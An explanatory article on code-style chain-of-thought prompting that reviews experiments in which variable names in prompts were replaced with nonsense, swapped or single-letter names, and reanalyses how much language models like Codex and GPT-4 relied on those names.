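# Meaningful and nonsense variable names in code-style chain-of-thought prompts for language models

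## What is a code-style chain of thought, and what does a variable name do in it?

A code-style chain of thought (Code CoT) is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes as program code before it gives its answer. The model puts each part of the problem into a variable, a named slot for a value, and later lines combine the variables until one of them holds the result. Programmers call a variable's name an identifier. The choice of identifier is mostly a matter of taste, because a program computes the same thing whether a variable is called `price` or `p`. Researchers can therefore change the names in a prompt, leave everything else alone, and measure whether the model still gets the answer right.

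A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well over a very large body of text, which usually includes a lot of source code. The text the user supplies is the prompt. A prompt may contain exemplars, which are worked examples of the task, followed by a new question. The weights do not change while the model processes the exemplars, so it continues their pattern from the prompt alone.

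Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps to the examples in a prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated it with a question about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard example gives only the question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought example also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. Given the standard example, it answers 27. Given the chain-of-thought example, it writes out its own steps and gets 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, eight chain-of-thought examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models in the study.

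Wei and colleagues then ran several prompt ablations, experiments that measure the effect of removing or changing one feature of a prompt. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy stayed about the same as with no steps, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave the same result, which makes sense because the model writes from left to right and can only draw on the text already there. Writing only an equation did not help much on GSM8K, though it did on problems of one or two steps. Something in the wording of the steps was therefore helping, at least on the harder problems. Code with descriptive variable names is close to an equation with some of those words put back.

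### Running the code, or only writing it

A language model can reason in code in two ways, and variable names matter differently in each. It can write a program and have an interpreter, software that runs the program line by line, compute the answer. Or it can write something that looks like a program and then produce the answer itself.

Running the code is meant to avoid the arithmetic mistakes that language models, at least those of 2022, made. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculated that a model getting each addition right 90% of the time would get fifty in a row right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They had the model write Python instead and let the interpreter do the arithmetic. With OpenAI's Codex, a model trained heavily on code, accuracy on GSM8K was 19.7% for direct answers, 63.1% for a chain of thought in prose and 71.6% for programs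 run in Python.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had much the same idea at the same time and tested how much of the benefit came from the interpreter. Their method scored 72.0% on GSM8K. When Codex had to write the program and also work out its result, the score fell to 23.2%, only a few points above answering directly and far below what the same model scored with steps in prose. But the prompts for this test added only the final answer to each program. A line such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` contains a formula and no result, so the model had to do all the arithmetic at once at the end. The comparison shows that Codex was a bad interpreter under those conditions, but not that unrun code is useless.

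One fix is to write the values down. In a format known as a scratchpad, the model follows each line of code with the current contents of the variables, so that `num_balls = 5` comes with a note that `num_balls` now holds 5. There is fairly direct evidence that models can use these written values. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to multiply long numbers step by step, then overwrote single values in the middle of its work. After they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if somebody edited the variable. The edits did not always affect the result. When the multiplier was 1, for instance, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered digit. Versions of the model trained on steps with only numbers and symbols, without words such as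 "carry", did about as well. Labels may matter more to a model given only a handful of exemplars, because this model had trained on the task, where each number always turns up in the same place.

For many problems, running the code also would not help. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) used code that was never run for a grammar task. The model stored pieces of a sentence in variables such as `main_subject`, then rewrote the sentence as a question. The hard part is deciding which words are the main subject, and Python has no command for that.

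The two forms can also mix. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets Python run every line it can and passes the rest to the language model. One problem lists an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks how many fruits there are. The model writes a loop that calls `is_fruit(object)` on each item. Because `is_fruit` is undefined, Python stops with an error, the language model supplies `True` for the orange, and Python continues counting until it reaches 7. Chain of Code scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. This was 12 percentage points higher than a chain of thought in prose.

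Practice has since moved towards running the code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which the model proposes a procedure, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the results to the model for the next step. Handwritten exemplars have also become much less useful. In the tests reported in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), recent models usually did as well or better without them. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that many models now reason in steps without being prompted to, and that telling two reasoning models to think step by step raised their average scores by only about 3%. A prompt with eight exemplars in Python that is never run is therefore no longer an obvious way to get good answers, but it is still a convenient way to study variable names, because the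 experimenter controls every name.

### One program with four sets of names

A notebook costs 4 dollars and Dana buys 6 of them. How much does Dana pay? Here is a four-line program for this problem, written with four kinds of variable name.

| Kind of name | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | `price = 4` | `count = 6` | `total = price * count` | `print(total)` | 24 |
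| Placeholder | `var1 = 4` | `var2 = 6` | `var3 = var1 * var2` | `print(var3)` | 24 |
| Nonce | `wug = 4` | `dax = 6` | `blick = wug * dax` | `print(blick)` | 24 |
| Swapped | `count = 4` | `total = 6` | `price = count * total` | `print(price)` | 24 |

The meaningful names are semantic labels, words whose ordinary sense describes the thing they name. A placeholder name is a neutral, conventional identifier that doesn't describe its content, though any programmer would recognise `var1` as a variable. A nonce name is an invented word with no established meaning. A swapped name is a meaningful word applied to the wrong thing. Mueller and colleagues used both nonce and swapped names in their grammar prompts. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary programs, using placeholders such as `var1` and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

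The swapped row moves all three names because exchanging only `price` and `count` would be a weak test. Since 4 × 6 equals 6 × 4, a model misled by the names would still answer 24. With all three names moved, a model that looks for the variable called `total` and reports its value will answer 6 instead of 24.

All four programs print 24 because Python uses the spelling of a name only to tell it from other names. Python's *Execution model*, the part of the language's manual that deals with names, states the rule: "Names refer to objects." When Python runs `price = 4`, it links the name to the number, and when `price` appears later, it follows the link. Let *r* be the renaming, so that *r*(`price`) = `wug` and so on. Suppose that up to some line every variable *x* in the original program holds the same value as *r*(*x*) in the renamed one. The next line then looks up equal values in both programs,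 so it computes equal results and stores them under matching names. Both programs start with nothing stored, so they agree after every line.

The argument requires that each variable get its new name everywhere it occurs, and that different variables get different names. If `wug` stood for both the price and the count, the second line would overwrite the 4 and the program would print 36. The new names also must not be words that the program already uses. Renaming `price` to `print`, for example, would break the last line.

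A less obvious condition for renaming without losing information is that the program must define whatever it names. Chain of Code deliberately breaks this condition. Renaming `is_fruit` to `wug` removes the information about what the function should do, because only the name conveyed it.

Experimenters rename the variables in the exemplars, and the model then uses the same names in its own steps. The names therefore have to be consistent across exemplars as well as within each program. Mueller and colleagues gave each part of the sentence the same name in every exemplar. If `wug` were the price in one exemplar and the count in another, the model would have little chance of working out which value to assign to it, and a drop in accuracy would reflect the inconsistent naming.

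Once these conditions hold, the renaming has not changed what the program computes, so any reliable change in accuracy must come from how the model reads or writes the text. When an interpreter runs the code, renaming can only lower accuracy by leading the model to write a different, incorrect program. When no interpreter runs it, the model can also misread its own variables while working out the answer. Neither kind of error proves that the *meaning* of the old names helped. Invented words are rare in training text and may split into more tokens than common ones, and either difference might cause errors by itself.

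### What a name does

A variable name refers to a stored value so that a later line can retrieve it, and the name's ordinary meaning can hint at what the value is. In the example, `price` does both, while `wug` only refers to the value. A swapped name still refers to its value correctly, but its meaning gives a false hint about what that value is.

Research on code has made this division before, in other terms. *NatGen* (2022) describes source code as having a formal channel, which interpreters use, and a natural channel, which consists of the habits of the people who write it. Le and colleagues likewise separate a program's structure from its human-readable names. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) starts from the idea that every program has two readers, a person who recovers its meaning and a machine that executes it. A language model is hard to classify because it could resemble either reader.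 It processes the names as words, using what it learned about them in training, and when the code isn't run, it also has to work through the program's steps itself.

The designers of early code prompts expected meaningful variable names to help the model. Chen and colleagues wrote that such names "help ground the model in language". Gao and colleagues used names like `num_apples_in_basket` to tie the program to the things in the question, though they noted that the meaning of a name doesn't affect how Python runs the program.

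A meaningful variable name could help because the model writes the name before the value. Once it has written `price =`, the word "price" is part of the text it is continuing, and a number with a dollar sign in the question becomes a likely next token. The name `wug` gives no such hint, so the model has to infer from the exemplars that `wug` always received the cost of one item, and apply that to a question about notebooks. Similarly, the third line, `total = price * count`, must appear in training text in many variants, while the model can learn `blick = wug * dax` only from the exemplars.

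Using a name without relying on its meaning requires variable binding, which is linking a name to its value or role within one context, whatever the name means elsewhere. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) calls it a fundamental operation in computation and studies how neural networks acquire it, using short programs in which one variable gets its value from a second, which got its value from a third. A model that binds variables well could use nonsense names such as `wug` and `dax` instead of English words.

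A model's label reliance is the extent to which its accuracy depends on the meaning of the variable names. A model that used names only as pointers would score the same on all four rows of the table. A model that used only their meanings would have to guess when given placeholders or nonce names, and swapped names would lead it to particular wrong answers, such as 6 dollars for Dana's notebooks. Real models could fall anywhere between these extremes.

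## What happened when the names in a grammar task were replaced or swapped?

In grammar tests by Mueller and colleagues, one model's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when nonsense words replaced descriptive variable names, and another's fell by one point. Variable names were a side issue in the paper, which was presented in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper mainly tested whether a model that sees a few examples learns the rule behind them or a shortcut that happens to give the same answers. The renaming results are hard to interpret without that larger experiment, because its design determines what information the model could have gotten from the names.

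### Two rules for making a question

The task is question formation, which means turning a statement into a yes/no question. One training sentence is "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", and the right answer is "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" The word that moves to the front is an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "has" or "haven't". (A small artificial grammar generated all the sentences, hence the unicorns.)

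At least two rules give this answer. One is to move the main auxiliary, which belongs to the main verb of the sentence. The other is to move the first auxiliary, whichever verb it belongs to. The first rule requires some grasp of how the sentence is built, while the second only requires reading from left to right. The sentence about yaks has only one auxiliary, so you can't tell from the answer which rule a model used.

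When a sentence's subject contains a clause, moving the main auxiliary to form a question gives a different result from moving the first auxiliary. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first auxiliary is "have", which is in the clause describing the zebras, and the main auxiliary is "haven't". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?" Moving the first one gives "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?", which is ungrammatical.

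Mueller and colleagues define their test sets by this difference. The structural rule moves the main auxiliary, and the positional rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules give the right answer for the exemplars and for the in-distribution test items, which are built like the exemplars. The out-of-distribution items differ from the exemplars in one controlled way, which is that only the structural rule gives the right answer. A model that had learned only the positional rule would therefore score 100% in distribution and 0% out of distribution. The in-distribution score is still useful, since a model that fails there hasn't learned the task at all.

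For all the models, most wrong answers came from moving the auxiliary without a "not" in it, rather than from either of these rules. Given "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak", a model making this mistake produces "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?" This question is grammatical and is wrong only because it drops the negation.

This habit makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that always picks the positive auxiliary is right whenever the main auxiliary is positive. If that is true of half the items, the model scores 50% without ever identifying the main auxiliary. The baseline is then about 50% rather than 0%, so a score of 76% is weaker evidence of ability than it appears.

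The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if its first word was correct, so "Haven't" was enough for the sentence about zebras. Renaming could therefore have caused errors later in the answers without lowering these percentages.

### The three prompts

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families, giving each up to eight exemplars followed by a new sentence. They had first tried no exemplars, but the models typically dropped the auxiliary and changed the verb, or answered "True" or "No".

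The prompts came in three forms. The first gave only statements and questions, with no steps. In the second, each example also explained in prose which words made up the sentence's main subject, main verb phrase and so on. The third, the Code CoT prompt, stored the same parts in Python variables and combined them into the question. The researchers wrote the steps by hand and chose the prompt format by trying variants on 100 training sentences.

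The paper gives an example of a filled-in variable for the sentence "The salamanders near my yaks that haven't entertained your unicorn have amused the newt." The model should write `main_subject = "The salamanders"`, leaving out the yaks and the clause that describes them. The variable name could help the model choose those words.

Each test set had 100 sentences, sampled at random from a larger collection. The researchers argue that 100 is enough because the artificial grammar allows few sentence structures, and the items differ mostly in vocabulary. They set the temperature to 0 for the OpenAI models, which makes a model pick the most probable token at each step, removing most of the randomness from its answers.

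On question formation, reasoning steps tended to raise accuracy in distribution but not out of distribution. However, the two models that did best on the grammar tasks overall, code-davinci-002 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, seemed to improve with Code CoT. Code-davinci-002 is a version of OpenAI's Codex, and Mueller and colleagues estimate that about 20% of its training text was code. They wanted to know how much the two models relied on the variable names.

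### Nonsense names and swapped names

Two versions of the prompt altered the names. One replaced names like `main_auxiliary` and `main_subject` with nonsense names such as `wug` and `dax`. The other swapped the names, so that `main_object` held "has entertained" and `main_vp`, short for main verb phrase, held "The newt". In both versions, each name kept the same role throughout the eight examples.

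The table gives the results with a 95% interval for each drop, calculated assuming that every score comes from 100 sentences. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Model | New names | Correct with original names | Correct with new names | Drop in points | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Nonce | 97% | 76% | 21 | 12 to 30 |
| GPT-4 | Nonce | 97% | 96% | 1 | −5 to 7 |
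| code-davinci-002 | Swapped | 98% | 83% | 15 | 7 to 24 |
| GPT-4 | Swapped | 97% | 97% | 0 | −6 to 6 |

Mueller and colleagues call these figures only "performance". The figures are almost certainly for the out-of-distribution sentences, because the paper introduces the analysis as a study of what affects out-of-distribution generalization. Their released evaluation script also appears to use that test set by default.

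The intervals matter because a score on 100 sentences is only an estimate of how the model would do on all sentences of the kind. They come from Newcombe's method for the difference between two percentages. The method starts with a separate interval for each score, using Wilson's formula, which works well even close to 0% or 100%. With *n* items, a proportion *p* correct and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

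(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 97 correct out of 100 this gives 91.5% to 99.0%, and for 76 out of 100 it gives 66.8% to 83.3%. Newcombe's method then combines the distances between each score and its limits. The smallest plausible drop uses the distances from 97 down to its lower limit and from 76 up to its upper limit, which gives 21 − √(5.5² + 7.3²) ≈ 12 points. The largest uses the other two distances, which gives 21 + √(2.0² + 9.2²) ≈ 30 points.

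The intervals for both of code-davinci-002's drops are well above zero. GPT-4 shows no sign of a drop, though 100 sentences are too few to rule out a modest one. An interval that reaches 7 points means GPT-4's errors could have risen from 3 in 100 to about 10 in 100, roughly tripling. The two models do seem to differ. Applying the same method to the gap between their drops gives an interval of about 9 to 31 points for nonce names and 5 to 25 for swapped names.

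The data do not show that nonsense names hurt code-davinci-002 more than misleading ones. The model scored 76% with nonsense names and 83% with misleading ones, but the interval for that 7-point difference runs from about −4 to 18, so the two conditions could be equally bad, or misleading names could be worse.

These calculations treat the scores as if they came from different sentences. The researchers probably used the same 100 each time, in which case a sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more precise. It would still show that nonce names made code-davinci-002 less accurate. The model got only 3 sentences wrong with the original names, so at most 3 can have gone from wrong to right, while at least 21 went from right to wrong. Even the most even split possible, 24 against 3, would come up by chance only about once in 20,000 times. The difference between nonce and swapped names could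 reach the usual 5% threshold, but only if at least 16 of the 17 sentences the model missed with swapped names were among the 24 it missed with nonce names.

With the original names, code-davinci-002 scored 97% in one comparison and 98% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings here, but GPT-4's one-point change with nonce names is no larger than this unexplained variation in code-davinci-002's baseline.

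The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. Another set of invented words, another way of swapping the names or another eight exemplars might have given different drops, and these four rows are not enough to calculate by how much. The original prompt may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers tuned its format on training sentences, presumably with the descriptive names in place, and report no such tuning for the renamed versions.

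### What the old names told the model

The notebook program in the previous section spelled out its whole calculation, but no Python in the grammar prompt defines a main auxiliary. A model has to infer the meaning from the name or the exemplars, and the exemplars are deliberately ambiguous, since the rule "take the first auxiliary" also works in all of them. The name `main_auxiliary` more or less indicates which rule to follow, but a model given `wug` instead could reasonably infer that it means the first auxiliary. Like the name of the undefined function `is_fruit` in Chain of Code, `main_auxiliary` conveys a meaning that the code doesn't define.

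The 21 points have at least two possible explanations. code-davinci-002 may have matched each nonce name to its meaning but tracked unfamiliar words unreliably. Or it may have tracked them well enough but no longer had the hint about which auxiliary to choose. In that case the prompt would be partly at fault, because it no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

In-distribution scores with the nonce names would help decide between these explanations. Both rules give the right answer on in-distribution sentences, so a model that had lost only the hint should still do well, while a model mixing up its variables should do badly. The paper gives only one score per model for each kind of renaming, so this comparison isn't available.

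Although the prompt was ambiguous, GPT-4 could also draw on its knowledge of English, which may explain its 96% score. Apart from the animals, the correct answers are ordinary English questions, and a model trained on a great deal of English has seen how such questions are formed. Mueller and colleagues remark that it is surprising to get ungrammatical output so easily from systems whose training rewards probable text. They also point out that much smaller models get close to 100% on the out-of-distribution sentences after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. GPT-4 may have inferred what `wug` meant from the exemplars, or it may have made little use of `wug` and written the question it would have written anyway.

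Accuracy without any steps is the natural benchmark for judging how much the code contributed. If GPT-4 gets about 97% with no steps, good names have almost no room to improve its score, which is known as a ceiling effect. For code-davinci-002, the same benchmark would show whether the nonce names removed a benefit or did harm. A score of 76% with no steps would mean that nonce names cancelled whatever the code had added, while 90% would mean that code with nonce names was worse than no code. Harm is a serious possibility, since steps tended not to improve out-of-distribution accuracy on this task.

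The comments in the Code CoT prompt, which are notes that Python skips, are a further complication. The paper describes replacing variable names but doesn't mention editing comments. If a comment that mentioned the main subject stayed next to a line beginning `dax =`, the model still had a meaningful label. GPT-4's 96% would then be weaker evidence that it can do without labels, and the drop for code-davinci-002 would be more striking because it happened with some of the help still there. The README for the files that Mueller and colleagues released describes the three original prompts and no renamed ones, so anyone who wants to repeat the test has to rebuild the renamed prompts from the examples in the paper.

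The swapped names mislabel the parts of the sentence, but they are still words like "main", "object" and "vp". Unlike `wug` and `dax`, they indicate that the code is about grammar and that the main clause is important. This might make up for some of the confusion they cause, which could explain why swapped names did no worse than nonsense names. However, the intervals are so wide that the result may not need an explanation.

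Mueller and colleagues conclude that code-davinci-002 is sensitive to terms like "subjects" and "verbs" and may be able to understand and use them, while GPT-4 can adapt to different terminology. The claim about code-davinci-002 is fair as a statement about accuracy, because changing the words changed its answers by more than chance would explain. Whether GPT-4 adapted to the terminology depends on whether it used the variables at all.

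### Did the answers follow from the variables?

Because a program can check the contents of the variables, Mueller and colleagues could compute two scores from the Code CoT output. Reasoning accuracy is how often the model put the right words into a variable. Faithfulness is how often its final answer agreed with what it had put there, right or wrong. In the salamander sentence, a model that writes `main_subject = "The salamanders"` is faithful to its own steps if its question begins with "Have the salamanders", but not if it begins with "Have the yaks". A model can also get the subject wrong and then use that wrong subject in its question, which lowers reasoning accuracy but not faithfulness.

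They also calculated both scores for a second task, tense reinflection, in which the model changes past-tense verbs to the present. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", the verb should become "entertains" to agree with "yak", but a model that uses only the nearest noun will write "entertain" to agree with "ravens". The Code CoT prompt for this task uses a single variable, `subjects_verbs`, which lists each noun with the verbs that belong to it. Reasoning accuracy is the share of verbs that the model lists under the right noun.

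The researchers compared the scores across models with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with both reasoning accuracy and faithfulness. The correlation between reasoning accuracy and faithfulness was 0.87.

The two scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.87, so models that filled in their variables badly also tended to disregard them. This surprised the researchers, who had expected weak models either to work out the parts correctly and then ignore them, or to get the parts wrong and base their answers on them. Either failure would have produced one high score and one low one. The researchers suggest that both skills may depend on a general ability to follow instructions.

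GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 were among the best on both measures, so with the original names their answers usually matched their variables. This would be expected if they were using the variables, but it doesn't prove that they were. A model that is good at grammar could find the main verb phrase once while filling in the code and again while writing the question, and the two would match without either depending on the other. Zhu and colleagues addressed this problem in their multiplication experiments by overwriting a value and checking whether the answer changed. Mueller and colleagues report no such edits.

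They also give these scores only for the unaltered prompt. Scoring the renamed prompts the same way would be more informative, because it would show where code-davinci-002 went wrong. If `wug` held the wrong auxiliary, the model had made its mistake in choosing what to store, which would suggest that the meaning of the old name had helped with that choice. If `wug` held the right auxiliary but the question still began with the wrong word, the model had failed to use what it had written, which would suggest that the old name had helped it retrieve the value.

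### One task and two old models

The renaming results come from a single task, question formation. The paper also used a Code CoT prompt for tense reinflection but reports no renaming for it. On that task, the code left in-distribution accuracy unchanged and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Question formation is also unusual because any fluent English speaker could give the answers without the steps, so these results don't show how much names matter when the task is unfamiliar.

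Two models are also too few to show why one was sensitive to the names and the other wasn't. GPT-4 was newer and generally more capable, but the two also differed in their training in ways that OpenAI has mostly not disclosed. According to the paper's summary, code-davinci-002 had no additional training on following instructions. Any of these differences could be responsible.

GPT-4 might have seen the test sentences during training, and Mueller and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They asked the GPT models whether they had seen the dataset, and their answers didn't indicate that they had. This is weak evidence, because a model has no reliable record of its training data. Prior exposure would help explain why GPT-4's score stays at 96% or 97% whatever the variables are called.

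Repeating the experiment on the same models would be difficult. OpenAI ended support for Codex during the project, and the researchers regained access only by applying to a research programme. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* lists 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for several related models, including text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning code-davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, a later version of GPT-4 than the one in the experiment.

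There appears to be no published replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), instead examines whether the internal activity of code models reveals a variable's role in a program, such as a "stepper", which moves through a series of values. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a variable with the role above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, the score of a classifier reading the model's internal activity fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to about 0.88. The score of a baseline that used only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than chance.

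Those models could evidently identify a variable's role from how the program used it. But the renaming left all the other names and the comments in place, and the surrounding code showed what the variable did. The grammar prompt contains much less information of this kind, since its code never defines what makes an auxiliary the main one.

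## Do other reasoning prompts written as code depend on their names?

On grade-school maths problems, Codex lost 11 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when its exemplars used single letters instead of descriptive names. Two groups found this separately with code-davinci-002, the model that lost 21 points in the grammar experiment. Other prompts depended much less on their names, and comparing the prompts gives some idea of how the names affected accuracy.

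### Single letters in programs that Python runs

In Gao and colleagues' method, the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. They call meaningful variable names "critical". Their clearest evidence is a test on maths word problems. One problem asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The researchers wrote the solution in three ways, and the last row shows how often Codex was right with each kind of prompt.

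| Descriptive names | Single letters | Single letters with comments |
|---|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | `a = 23` | `# Olivia has $23`, then `a = 23` |
| `bagels = 5` | `b = 5` | `# number of bagels bought`, then `b = 5` |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | `c = 3` | `# price of each bagel`, then `c = 3` |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | `d = b * c` | `# total price of bagels`, then `d = b * c` |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | `e = a - d` | `# money left`, then `e = a - d` |
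| 71.8% | 59.0% | 69.0% |

The scores are probably for GSM8K, where the same method got 72.0% in the main experiment. Codex did worse with single-letter variable names and no comments than with steps in ordinary prose, which scored 63.1%.

Python does the arithmetic, so Codex must have made the extra mistakes while writing the program. Suppose it writes the last line of Olivia's program as `e = a - c`. Python then subtracts the price of one bagel from 23 and returns 20 instead of 8. To write the correct line, `e = a - d`, Codex has to work out that `d` holds the money spent by looking back to `d = b * c` and then to the lines for `b` and `c`, which the name `money_spent` would make unnecessary.

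Chen and colleagues had designed their prompts around the same idea, which they call binding meaning to variables. For a question about interest, the model creates a variable called `interest_rate` for the unknown, gives descriptive names to the sums of money that depend on it, and writes an equation connecting them. To test how much the descriptive names helped, they replaced them with `a`, `b` and `c`. In a separate test, they had the model write the whole calculation as one equation, with no intermediate steps. They used GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems called SVAMP, and FinQA, which asks questions about companies' financial reports.

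| Dataset | Descriptive names | Single letters | One equation | Loss from letters, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.6% | 60.2% | 45.8% | 11.4 | 7.8 to 15.0 |
| FinQA | 64.5% | 61.6% | 58.9% | 2.9 | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 85.2% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 1.4 | −1.8 to 4.6 |

The intervals follow from the sizes of the test sets, which have between 1,000 and about 1,300 questions, and treat each pair of scores as independent. Only the GSM8K loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. (An earlier version of the paper has the same figures for GSM8K and FinQA but an even smaller loss on SVAMP, from 83.6% to 83.0%.)

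Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of variables, and this seems right. One SVAMP problem asks what you pay for a pack of DVDs that costs 76 dollars, with 25 dollars off. The program needs a single subtraction, and both numbers are in the question next to the words that explain them. GSM8K problems usually need several steps, and the results of the early steps aren't in the question. For example, the total Olivia spent on bagels isn't in her question, so the name `money_spent` is the only description of it in the text.

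The one-equation scores fit this explanation. On all three datasets, switching to letters lowered scores by roughly half as much as removing the steps altogether, so names helped most on the datasets where steps did. Gao and colleagues found something similar. Codex scored 59.0% with letters, and 47.8% on GSM8K when it wrote a single expression such as `5 + 2 + 2`. Neither paper tested the two kinds of variables separately, but if names mainly keep track of intermediate results, renaming only the intermediate variables should cause most of the drop in scores, and renaming only the ones copied from the question should have little effect.

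Chen and colleagues sorted 198 answers marked wrong that Codex gave with descriptive names on TAT-QA, another financial dataset. In 47% of them, the model had put a wrong value into a variable; in 33%, it had the right values but combined them wrongly; and in 15%, it had done both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Sorting the errors from programs with single-letter names in the same way would show which kind of mistake descriptive names prevent. A rise in wrong values would mean that names help the model find numbers in the question, while a rise in wrong combinations would mean that they help it keep track of what it has already calculated.

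These results are easier to interpret than the grammar results. The letters `a`, `b` and `c` are common identifiers that appeared often in Codex's training data, so the doubt about rare words like `wug` mostly doesn't apply. Replacing `main_auxiliary` also removed a hint about the grammar task, whereas Olivia's question contains everything needed to solve it, whatever the variables are called. Codex was therefore probably using the names to keep track of what each value meant.

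Some of the loss could still be due to the particular prompts used. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 exemplars for most datasets and kept the 4 to 8 that did best on a validation set, presumably with descriptive names. When they used only two exemplars, the choice of exemplars moved the score by as much as 7 points, though the variation shrank with more exemplars. But Gao and colleagues got a loss of almost the same size with a different prompt, which makes this explanation less likely.

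### Comments can do the same job

In the third column of Olivia's program, the variables are still single letters, but a comment before each line describes it. These comments recovered 10.0 of the 12.8 points lost by using single letters. If the test used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the margin of error on the remaining 2.8 points is about 3.5 either way, so the comments may have made up for the whole loss. Codex evidently needed a description of each quantity, but putting it in the variable's name or on the line above made little difference.

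This complicates another of the paper's experiments, on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In Colored Objects, the model answers questions such as what colour the item to the right of the stress ball is, and in Date, it works out the date a certain number of days from now. The prompts for both tasks had comments and descriptive names. Gao and colleagues first deleted the comments, which lowered accuracy slightly but left it above that of a chain of thought in prose. Then they also replaced the names with random characters, and accuracy fell below that of prose. The full prompt had scored 8.8 points above prose on Colored Objects and 11.4 points above it on Date, so the two changes together must have lowered accuracy by more than those amounts.

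The order of the changes may explain why names seem to matter in this experiment and comments hardly do. If names and comments describe the same quantities, whichever is removed first will look unimportant because the other remains. If the researchers had replaced the names first and then deleted the comments, the comments might have looked critical. Comments can mask the effect of renaming in this way. On the maths test, replacing names with letters lowered the score by 2.8 points with comments and 12.8 without them. Any comments left in the renamed grammar prompts could also have masked the effect of renaming.

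### Prompts in which nobody runs the code

Two other groups changed the names in prompts where the code only presents the problem and no interpreter runs it. Both kept the original text in the comments.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *The Magic of IF*, gave code-davinci-002 stories with a missing event. One story begins with the Smiths having their holidays and ends with a boy called Ty running happily to his new toy. The model has to write what happened in between. The prompt is a short program that calls `premise()` and then, if `hypothesis()` is true, calls `ending()`. Each function contains a comment with its part of the story, and the model fills in the missing one. The researchers then renamed the functions `functionA`, `functionB` and `functionC`.

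The renaming made very little difference. Several measures scored each answer's similarity to one written by a person. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words, fell from 64.9 to 64.6. ROUGE-L, which looks for words the two texts share in the same order, fell from 39.6 to 39.1. One measure rose. On a second task, rewriting the ending of a story after changing an earlier event, BERTScore fell from 82.5 to 82.2. These measures are crude because a good explanation can share few words with the reference. Still, with 3,561 stories in the first task and 1,871 in the second, a large effect would probably have shown up.

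Another of their tests shows that Codex used the meaningless names. They kept the names `functionA`, `functionB` and `functionC` but changed which function held which part of the story. In the example they print, the only change is that `functionB` and `functionC` are swapped, so the happy ending comes before the event that was supposed to cause it. BERTScore fell from 64.6 to 58.5 on the first task and from 82.2 to 55.2 on the second. If Codex had relied only on the comments, swapping the labels should have changed almost nothing. It must have linked each label to its part of the story, which is variable binding with names that have no relevant meaning.

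This was an easy case for binding, however, because the program for the first task has only three functions and a comment at the top still tells the model to write a hypothesis that explains the ending. Deleting that instruction while keeping the function names did more harm than renaming the functions, lowering BERTScore to 62.9 on the first task and 77.0 on the second. As with Olivia's bagels, other words in the prompt may have supplied the information that meaningful names would have given.

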